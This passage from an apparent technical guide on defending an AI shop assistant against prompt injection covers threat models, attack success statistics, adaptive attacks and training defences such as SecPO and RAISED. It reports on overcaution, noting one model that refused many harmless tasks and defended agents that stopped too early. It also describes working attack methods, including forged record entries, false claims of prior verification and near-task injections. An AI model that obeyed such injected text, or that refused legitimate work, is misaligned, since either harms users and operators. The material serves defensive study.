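All of these theorems are about whether a model can generate some text, whether a prompt makes that text likely, or whether a filter can classify it. The shop loses money only when its payment software acts on a refund request. That software can check that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount exceeds neither what the customer paid nor £100. These checks do not depend on what persuaded the model to make the request, so a prompt hidden in a time-lock puzzle has no more effect on them than an ordinary lie.

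The theorem on output filters does not apply to such checks either, because it assumes the harm is hard to recognise, and a £5,000 refund is easy to recognise. But the payment software cannot distinguish a £35 refund for an undamaged kettle from a legitimate one, so that refund passes every check. The cap cannot prevent that payment, but it limits the loss from any one refund to £100, even if the model's reachable set contains every possible text.

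## Robustness against an attacker with a stated budget

The payment software cannot catch every improper refund, so the shop needs to know how hard it is to make the assistant request one. That depends on the attacker. An assistant that withstands a customer who tries three emails in one evening may fail against a criminal who spends a month and several thousand pounds finding the right wording.

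### The terms of a threat model

A claim of robustness is testable only if it specifies the attacker's goal, what they can write and see, what they know, and how many attempts and how much money or computation they have.

The goal has to be specific enough for a tester to check, such as "a refund request on an order that arrived more than 30 days ago". "Makes the assistant misbehave" is too vague.

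Access covers what the attacker can write and what they see in return. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who have the model's parameters, those who see only the probabilities it computes, and those who see only the finished text. The shop's customers see only the text, and an outside seller usually sees nothing.

Security engineers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. This knowledge helped attackers against MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when designed without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time when designed with full knowledge of it.

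An attacker's attempts are hard to count because a text written once may be read many times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of a single email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that can compromise every agent that summarises it. Similarly, the outside seller writes a product title once, but each customer enquiry that brings the title into the assistant's context is another attempt, with no extra effort from the seller. If a title works in one reading out of 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 readings is over 99%.

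### Average-case, worst-case and budgeted robustness

Let F be the set of outcomes the shop forbids. Average-case robustness means that inputs drawn from a stated distribution rarely lead to an outcome in F. The shop's test on 10,000 old emails measured this. Worst-case robustness means that no input leads to an outcome in F or, in control terms, that the reachable set contains nothing in F. The shop could establish this for a fixed menu of inputs but not for free text.

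Budgeted robustness lies between the two. Let B be the limits that the threat model places on access, knowledge, attempts and spending. A system is robust within B, with tolerance ε, if

Pr{ attacker A obtains an outcome in F } ≤ ε for every attacker A who stays within B.

This standard is still demanding, because "every attacker" includes the cleverest one who can work within the limits. But unlike worst-case robustness, it allows dangerous inputs to exist if finding them would exceed those limits.

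In classical computer security, a system's work factor is the effort needed to break it. A thief guessing a four-digit PIN needs about 5,000 guesses on average. If the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, the thief's chance falls to 3 in 10,000, although the PIN is no harder to guess than before. A designer can therefore improve budgeted robustness by making each attempt less likely to work, making attempts require more effort, or allowing fewer of them.

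Researchers disagree about how much credit a defence deserves for increasing the resources an attack requires. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that defenders should aim for attacks to require more resources than realistic opponents have, rather than for perfect robustness. Nasr and colleagues accept computational hardness as a basis for security when it is on the scale of cryptography, but think a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in that sense.

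The shop needs to know whether an attack costs the attacker more than it earns. The search is mostly a one-off cost, because a wording that works can be reused. If finding one costs £300 and each refund brings in £100, the attacker profits from the fourth refund onwards.

### Success by attempt and by task

An attack success rate of 1% could describe two very different systems. In one, every attempt on every task has an independent 1% chance of success. In the other, attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never succeed on the rest.

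| Attempts per task | Tasks breached if each attempt has an independent 1% chance | Tasks breached if 1 task in 100 always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |

The first system is nearly useless against a patient attacker. The second has one serious flaw that its developer can look for and perhaps repair.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. If each attempt breaches task i with probability pᵢ, the expected share of tasks breached within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks. For a given average pᵢ, this share is largest when all tasks are equally vulnerable. The middle column is therefore an upper bound, unless the attacker learns from failures and makes later attempts better than the first.

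In Gray Swan's November 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If all targets had been equally vulnerable, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, but the single-attempt rate was still a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

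The number of attempts can also change which model looks safest. Cisco tested jailbreaks on 15 commercial models, comparing single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and escalate (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). The attack success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates for single prompts, in the low single digits, but their rates rose to between 11% and 16% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single prompts but the lowest in conversations, about 8%.

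A large number of successful attacks does not show broad coverage either, because many of them may be the same attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working injections against a small model and the other found 4,282, yet retraining on the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons. The researchers attribute this partly to tools reusing one trick with new wording. Both tools had checks meant to enforce variety, but these measured differences in wording, and one tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

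A useful report therefore gives the share of tasks breached after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 attempts, along with the results for each task and the kinds of attack that worked.

### Measuring the attacker's computation

Counting attempts gives each one equal weight, however much computation it takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it processes. They report the results in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

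Risk after a given number of attempts is the share of harmful requests that have succeeded so far. An attacker stops work on a request once it succeeds. Plotting risk against the average computation used per request, for each number of attempts, gives a risk-compute curve. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the first point on the curve where at least half the requests have succeeded.

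Suppose an attacker tries four requests, and each attempt uses 10 units of compute. One request succeeds on the first attempt, one on the third, one on the fifth, and one never does. The risk reaches 50% at the third attempt. By then the attacker has made one attempt on the first request and three on each of the others. These ten attempts use 100 units, so the compute to 50% risk is 100/4 = 25 units per request.

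The study tested three families of jailbreak on ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using two collections of harmful requests and at most ten attempts per request. Gradient-based attacks use the model's gradients to choose a string of extra tokens. Refinement attacks use a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure. Template attacks insert the request into one of eight stock prompts that disguise it. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs, on the larger collection of requests.

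| Model | Gradient-based | Refinement | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example conversations | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preferred replies | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
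| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

A gradient-based attack took 20 times the resources against the largest of three Qwen2.5 models as against the smallest, but a template attack took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose whichever method takes fewer resources, so the increase for template attacks matters more. Template attacks still succeeded on 94% of requests against the largest model within ten attempts.

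Even the 20-fold rise is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and each step of a gradient-based attack requires running the target model many times. Most of the increase would therefore have occurred even if both models had failed after the same number of steps. The formula for attack compute also counts the program that judges whether each reply is harmful. That program uses the same compute whatever the target's size, which reduces the measured increase for template attacks. At the text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, a single judgement should take about 30 TFLOPs, which is more than several of the totals in the table, so the absolute figures are less reliable than the rankings.

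Tulu 3 has 8 billion parameters, and its developers released a copy from each stage of training. The three later copies were all harder to attack than the first, untrained one, but the earliest of the three was the hardest. By the final copy, the success rate of template attacks within ten attempts had risen from 50% to 90%. A developer who tests only an intermediate copy could therefore overestimate the security of the finished product.

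The computation an attack needed also varied with the kind of harm. In one safety-trained model, the hardest category took about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk as the easiest. An average over all categories can therefore overstate or understate the computation an attacker needs to get help with one particular crime.

The study stopped each attack after ten steps, so "not reached" means only that the attack had not reached 50% by then. Nasr and colleagues put the standard gradient-based attack at 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 candidates, whereas Ehghaghi and colleagues tested 128 candidates in each of ten steps, or 1,280. Their gradient-based runs took three to ten hours for 200 requests on a single processor, or one to three minutes per request, which is too little time to deter an attacker. The study is also limited because its models are much smaller than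 the leading commercial ones and its attacks were not adapted to any defence.

Attackers don't always need access to the target model's parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on another model with 8 billion parameters, where 15% of the requests succeeded within ten attempts, though the success rate soon levelled off.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would pay to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably enough to get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. These prices are for jailbreaks, so the shop cannot use them to predict what an attacker would pay to get an improper refund.

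### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A low attack success rate can also mean that the testers used weak attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences relied on carefully worded instructions, extra training, separate programs that detect attacks, or checks meant to be hidden from attackers. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed collection of old attacks or with general-purpose search programs on a small budget.

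Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack method for each defence. In the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores their effect on the defended system, keeps the promising ones and uses the scores to propose better ones. These attacks defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One of the detectors did somewhat better, but attacks on it still succeeded 71% of the time.

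More than 500 people also took part in an online attack contest. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario despite limited information and feedback. A tester who relies on software alone may therefore miss attacks that people can find.

These results do not show how large a budget an attacker needs to break each defence. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had ample computation because they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all. In some tests, the attack program also received a detector's confidence score after each try, which a customer of the shop would not see. They also tested different defences on different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

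Whatever the defence, a tester has to design the attack after seeing it, and should give human attackers its full details. Someone should also check apparent successes by hand, since the programs that grade replies can be fooled. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues note, a test that finds no successful attack has only failed to prove that the defence is broken.

### Published figures in late 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 by attempt and by scenario. In the table, "off" means without the safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection. "On" adds programs that inspect incoming text for injections and, in the browser test, a program that blocks risky actions.

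| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, off / on | Scenarios breached, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attack program | 200 | 9.26% / 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attack program | 200 | 56.87% / 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% / 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |

With the stronger attack program, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters but reduced the number of breached scenarios by only two. The success rate per attempt matters to an operator who blocks an attacker after a few failures, while the number of breached scenarios matters to one who allows 200 attempts. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable to the earlier program with the safeguards on, about 98% would have been breached. The actual share was 45%, so the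 weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios.

Anthropic calls the coding tests deliberately permissive because Gray Swan trained the attack programs on the same scenarios used in the evaluation. Real attackers usually cannot practise on their target, and they are more likely to be detected if they make many attempts. But Gray Swan trained the earlier program against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1, so that test is less adaptive than Nasr and colleagues recommend.

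The card also shows that a test of one model can partly measure another. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber and biological risks sometimes pass a request to an older model. In the stronger coding test, they passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only in those requests, and in none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result may make Fable 5.1 look more robust than it is, because the classifiers did not choose the requests at random. In any case, Anthropic's customers get the whole system, including the older model.

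A separate Gray Swan benchmark consists of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several other models, so nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1. With injection safeguards off, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 with probability 0.1% in one attempt, 0.7% in 10 and 1.0% in 15. The rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% for tasks on a computer screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for agents that use other tools, the category closest to the shop's assistant.

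The same model can score differently when a benchmark changes. Claude Opus 5's summer figure of 2.0% within 15 attempts came from a version with 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). By September, Gray Swan had added hundreds of attacks and nine scenarios, and Opus 5 scored 4.8%. The switch to older models for some requests was also new, so the harder attacks may not explain the whole difference.

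Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Gray Swan published independent results for the newest models in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% and 2.5% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose parameters are public. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model. A shop's choice of model can therefore greatly affect how often attacks succeed.

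OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, so 2.87% of indirect injections succeed. If each attempt has an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 35% of the time. If the failures come from a few tasks where the defense always fails, the rate would stay at 2.87% after 15 attempts.

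Attackers vary as much as models do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a public contest held in November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, succeeded at least once. A requirement based on the average participant would not cover the people most likely to cause a loss.

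### A budget for the support assistant

The shop can base the attacker's budget on how much they could gain. Suppose its fraud checks limit each person to 40 customer accounts, the assistant answers at most five emails per account each week, and the payment software allows each account one refund a week. Staff audit all refunds every Friday. A dishonest customer has 200 attempts before the audit and can gain at most 40 × £100 = £4,000. Few people would knowingly spend more than that on the attack, so the shop sets the budget at £5,000 to leave a margin.

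An outside seller has a different budget. Suppose a seller can list 20 products, each of which comes up in 50 customer enquiries a month. The seller then gets 1,000 attempts a month, but can write only 20 different titles. The shop cannot easily put a price on its customers' addresses, so it uses the same £5,000.

| Term | Dishonest customer | Outside seller |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A refund request that the returns policy forbids | An email that gives the seller a customer's address or order history |
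| Access | Writes emails and delivery notes; reads the replies | Writes product titles; sees nothing unless the attack works |
| Knowledge | The system prompt, tools and safeguards, but no passwords or keys | The same |
| Attempts | 200 emails per scenario | 20 titles per scenario, each read in 50 enquiries |
| Money | £5,000 for computation and skilled help | £5,000 for computation and skilled help |
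| Pass mark | At most 2 of 100 scenarios breached | No scenario breached |

The pass mark counts scenarios because a thief needs only one working email. It is stricter for the seller because the shop can absorb a few bad refunds but cannot take back a leaked address. The testers have to adapt their attacks to the assistant customers will use, with its safeguards on, and to any older model that may answer in place of the usual one. If the shop or its supplier changes the assistant, its safeguards or the older model, the result no longer applies.

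An assistant that refused every request would pass this test, so the shop also requires it to handle at least 95 of 100 honest cases correctly during the attacks. This condition excludes some real defences. In the experiment on repeated injections that Help Net Security describes, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own defence, but it discarded whole documents along with the injections, and the agent it protected completed only 16% of its users' tasks.

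## Training a model to weigh text by its source

The shop's test plan sets how often attacks may succeed. To train a model that passes, a developer also needs to define correct behaviour on an attacked input. Several recent methods define it as invariance, meaning that adding an attacker's instruction to untrusted text should not change what the system does.

### Information and authority

In Gong and colleagues' notation, where u is the untrusted part of the input, the system should behave on the attacked input (t, u′) as it would have on the clean input (t, u). *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard by comparing a model before and after defensive training. Given the attacked text, the trained model should complete the user's task as often as the original model does on the clean text, and meet the attacker's goal no more often than the original does by accident.

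A model's output should still depend on the content of the untrusted text u. An email about a cracked kettle and an email about a lost parcel need different replies. The model must also sometimes follow instructions in u. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a website that tells an agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. If the user asked for a password change, the agent has to follow that step.

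The requirement must therefore allow the model to use untrusted text as information about what has happened and how to carry out a step, but must not allow that text to change the model's goal.

In their paper on the SecPO training method, Chen and colleagues distinguish three goals for a defence. A model can ignore an injected instruction, process it as data (for example, translate it when the user wants the whole document translated), or follow it only when it is consistent with the trusted request. They trained for the first goal and consider the third an open problem. The shop needs the third because a stranger's email saying "please refund my kettle" is itself an instruction.

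### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes an early method for training a model to weigh text by its source. It ranks system messages first, then user messages, the model's own output and finally tool results. The paper calls a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranking ones, and misaligned if it conflicts with them or has nothing to do with them. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should obey a customer who asks it to reply in Spanish, but not one who tells it to sell a car for $1.

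To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the team split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranking text, which is an early form of the invariance.

The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to system prompt theft by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. These results come from benchmarks of fixed attacks on a model that is now obsolete. The training also made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues simplified the rule by treating every instruction from web pages and tools as misaligned, so their training could not teach a model when to follow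 a website's legitimate directions.

This training also makes a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model learns to give more influence to any text under a privileged label. If the shop's developers pasted product titles into the system prompt, they would give outside sellers the shop's authority.

### Preference training on simulated injections

Later methods train the model on pairs of replies, one good and one bad. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) builds each pair from an ordinary collection of instructions and data. For example, the trusted instruction might be to provide a recipe for a named dish, and the data might be "Omelette".

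1. The program picks an unrelated instruction, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and inserts it into the data.
2. The original model answers the clean request. Its omelette recipe becomes the good reply.
3. The original model answers the yoga question alone. That answer becomes the bad reply.
4. Training on the attacked input makes the recipe more likely relative to the yoga answer.

The application puts untrusted data in a separate "input" role, so the model can learn to disregard instructions found there.

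The method's predecessor, *SecAlign* (2024), always put the injection at the end of the data in its training examples. When the Meta-SecAlign team trained Llama 3.3 70B this way, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, that was often the user's own request, so the model returned nothing. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the model completed 15.5% of the tasks when trained with injections only at the end, and 84.5% when about half of them were moved to the beginning.

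Training cut the success rate of fixed attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, a benchmark of simpler tasks with an instruction planted in the data. The model lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight tests of usefulness. But the team concluded that prompt injection was not solved. Attackers who used the model's gradients to adapt their text to it succeeded 47.1% of the time on a third benchmark, compared with 98.1% against the original model.

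### SecPO's ideal model

SecPO, published in October 2026 by a group that includes some of the same researchers, changes both the training target and the attacks used in training.

Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

−log σ(m), where m = β log[π(good)/π₀(good)] − β log[π(bad)/π₀(bad)].

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the original. In DPO, both models receive the attacked input. Chen and colleagues argue that this keeps the new model close to the behaviour that training is meant to remove, because the original model often follows the injected instructions.

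They instead imagine an ideal model that satisfies two conditions:

- Its response to an attacked input has the same probabilities as if the injection were absent.
- Its response to a clean input has the same probabilities as the original model's.

Together, the conditions mean that the ideal model responds to an attacked input as the original model responds to the clean one. The trainers don't have the ideal model, but they made the attacked input themselves, so they have the clean version and can run the original model on it. SecPO therefore computes π₀ from the clean input and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

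Suppose the original model prefers the recipe to the yoga answer by 1,000 to 1 on clean text, but prefers the yoga answer by 10 to 1 after the injection. Partway through training, the new model prefers the recipe by 100 to 1 on the attacked text. This is a 1,000-fold improvement on the original model's preference on the attacked text, which DPO uses as its baseline. But it is still ten times weaker than the original model's preference on the clean text, which is SecPO's baseline. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, SecPO therefore adjusts the model about 1.7 times as strongly as DPO does on this example. The extra adjustment is largest for the injections that misled the original model most.

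SecPO also uses adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and then training it on the attacks. For each example, one language model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds, and another language model scores the results. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the program keeps the best injection. This took 18 hours on 16 data-centre processors for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The team then reused the same injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with these results:

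| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | Attacker | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | Six templates | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, evolutionary search | Adaptive, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, tree search | Adaptive, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, attacker model trained on the target | Adaptive, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| DTaP, 1,838 agent cases | Fixed | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

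The two defences perform almost equally well against SEP's fixed attacks, but the highest success rate among adaptive attacks was 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Both of SecPO's changes contributed. Adversarial training with the old DPO formula reduced the success rate of the evolutionary search from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new formula reduced it further to 13.3%.

The trained model was about as useful as the original on the benchmarks measured. It averaged 89.1% on six tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, compared with 88.9% for the original. On AgentDyn, which has 60 agent tasks in which the data should change the next step, both models completed 71.7%. Chen and colleagues contrast this with Claude Opus 5, which completed 70.0%, partly because it refused many harmless tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%.

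The adaptive attackers could not see SecPO's parameters, and the team turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning during training and testing. The attacks that still succeeded tended to present an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. In one case, the model was repairing the user's software when it read project documentation claiming that the tests would pass only if it also wrote and ran some extra code, and it did so. Successful attacks on AgentDojo cost an average of $34.90 each, far below the shop's £5,000 attack budget. The shop would be relying on most attacks failing, whatever amount it expects an attacker to spend.

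### Copying the model's own clean behaviour

RAISED, also from October 2026, aims at the same invariance but gives more weight to legitimate directions in untrusted text. Dhouib and colleagues found that earlier defensive training could make agents stop too soon. In one case, the original model used its tools to retrieve a verification code and changed a password. The defended version stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to finish alone.

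To avoid this, they have a frozen copy of the original model generate small simulated tasks with tools and an automatic check for success. Many of these tasks require following directions in a tool's output. The frozen model solves them on clean text, and the program records its probabilities for each next token. In a separate run, without seeing the user's request, the frozen model writes injections to insert into the tool results. A second copy, the student, then trains on both clean and attacked versions of each task. At every token, it learns to match the probabilities the frozen model computed from the clean text.

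Dhouib and colleagues call this self-distillation. It leaves useful directions in place in both versions, so only the injection has to lose its effect. On two models, with fixed attacks only, they compared RAISED with the original models and with the Meta-SecAlign recipe, which they call SecAlign++. These are the results for Gemma-4-12B:

| Measure | Original | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
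| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 74.8% | 80.5% |
| AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed without attacks | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |

The advantage in usefulness may depend on the model, since the Meta-SecAlign recipe did not reduce Qwen3.6-27B's score on AgentDyn in Chen and colleagues' experiments. RAISED's resistance to attack is also less certain than SecPO's. Meta-SecAlign had low attack success rates on fixed tests too, but adaptive attackers later broke it.

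In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained five reasoning models to treat clean and attacked prompts alike. One version of the training matched the model's output across the two kinds of prompt, and the other matched its internal activity just before the reply begins. For gpt-oss-20b, fixed attacks on one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output matching and 29.6% against activity matching. On another benchmark, a trained attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against output matching and 37.0% against activity matching. Neither version protected a small Gemma model against adaptive attacks. Overall, matching internal activity gave more protection but reduced usefulness somewhat more.

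### Mock tool results

Developers who cannot retrain a model might try to use the ranking of sources it has already learned. Tool results rank lowest, so an application could present untrusted text as the result of a fake tool call. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expected this to help but found that it often made attacks easier.

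The experiments covered seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three tasks: marking a maths answer right or wrong, scoring a reply from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two replies. For each prompt layout, attacker models had seven turns to improve a piece of text meant to win a good verdict. The text then had to work unchanged on 60 new questions, so the attack adapted to the layout but not to each question. The mock tool result clearly increased attack success in 29 of 60 comparisons and reduced it in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. In most cases, honest answers received similar marks under the different layouts, so the choice of layout had little effect on usefulness.

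On the maths task, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 43% of the time when the answer to be marked was in a user message and 60% when it was in a mock tool result. A written warning not to trust the answer reduced the success rate to 2% for user messages, but the rate for tool results was 63% even with a warning.

Many successful attacks claimed that another program had already checked the answer. Gros and Gleave suggest that models believe such claims more readily in tool results because, during training, tools such as calculators and search engines are usually right. A tool result can be a highly credible source of facts even if it has no authority to give orders. The same role marker conveys both the lack of authority and the credibility, so a developer who marks text as a tool result to remove its authority may accidentally make it more credible.

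### Instructions close to the user's task

The yoga question is easy to recognise as out of place in a request for a recipe. Gong and colleagues tested whether models also resist injections that ask for something close to the correct answer, such as the workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. In one of their banking tasks, the user wants to schedule a payment of 50.0, and the injected instruction changes the amount to 51.0.

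The evaluation used ten collections of language tasks and gave each attacker three fixed instructions per task, the same for every model. The table shows how often at least one of the three instructions worked.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Close but incorrect | Close and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
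| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

These attacks were not adapted to the model, so the figures do not show what a determined attacker could achieve. An automatic judge decided which attacks worked, and it agreed with human judges in 91% to 93% of the cases they checked. In the agent tests, attacks with close goals also succeeded more often, but the comparison is weaker because a close attack could count as successful once the model requested the wrong action, while an unrelated one had to pass the benchmark's own check of the outcome.

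Meta-SecAlign's result suggests that it learned partly to reject changes of subject, which makes sense because its training paired each task with a random instruction. SecPO appears to do better. The DTaP cases included 481 injections close to the user's task, which succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. But these were also fixed attacks, and Gong and colleagues did not test SecPO.

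A close injection is harder to recognise, but it still breaks the invariance because the attacker's text contains an instruction. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would use the payment amount the user gave and ignore the instruction to change it.

### False facts without an order

Perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop an attack that contains no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's data into a trusted part, which the agent's tools generate, and an untrusted part, which outsiders can write. In an email record, the trusted part includes the sender's name, which the mail service supplies, and the untrusted part includes the body, which the sender writes. Agent data injection makes the model mistake some untrusted data for trusted data.

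The attacker writes text that imitates the layout of a record. In an email, for example, ordinary software still treats this text as part of the body, but the model may read it as a second email from a trusted colleague. The imitation does not have to be exact, because the model infers the structure instead of applying strict rules. The agent then carries out the user's own request based on a false fact. In one demonstration, a user told a coding agent to apply a fix only if it came from the project's maintainer, and the agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's.

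Choi and colleagues compared attacks that falsify data with ordinary injection on a version of AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2 without extra safeguards. All the attacks were fixed. Of the 935 that gave instructions, 0.2% succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the 108 that falsified data. A commercial-style filter caught about a third of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed the problem, that Choi knew of no fix, and that there were no public reports of criminals using such attacks.

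Adding random codes that outsiders cannot guess to the names of the data fields reduced the attack success rate to 28.7%. The agent completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks with this defence and 86.5% without it. The codes worked when the attacker had to forge a particular field, but not when the agent added up a list that included the attacker's fake entry.

Suppose a dishonest customer writes a delivery note that imitates an entry in the order record and states that staff have approved a refund. An assistant that perfectly separated instructions from data would still not catch this, because the note contains no instruction. It would also need to track the source of each fact, so that it could tell the customer wrote the approval.

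Even a model that knows the source of a text could still be fooled by a plain lie about a cracked kettle, because knowing who made a claim does not show whether it is true. *SPA* (2026) describes a similar attack on payments, in which an agent performs the steps the user wanted but takes the recipient's bank account from text the attacker wrote. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to use this kind of misleading information more often, for example by writing a false bug report that leads an agent to install their software. They note that the right behaviour is hard to specify here because people can be deceived in the same way.

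The shop can still decide which outcomes may depend on what the customer claims. A claim of damage may affect the reply and whether the assistant requests a refund. But the price on record, the account that receives the money and the £100 limit should be fully invariant to untrusted text, staying the same whatever the email contains. Training can make a model more likely to follow this rule, but the payment software can guarantee it by taking those values from the shop's own records.

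## Limiting what a steered model can do

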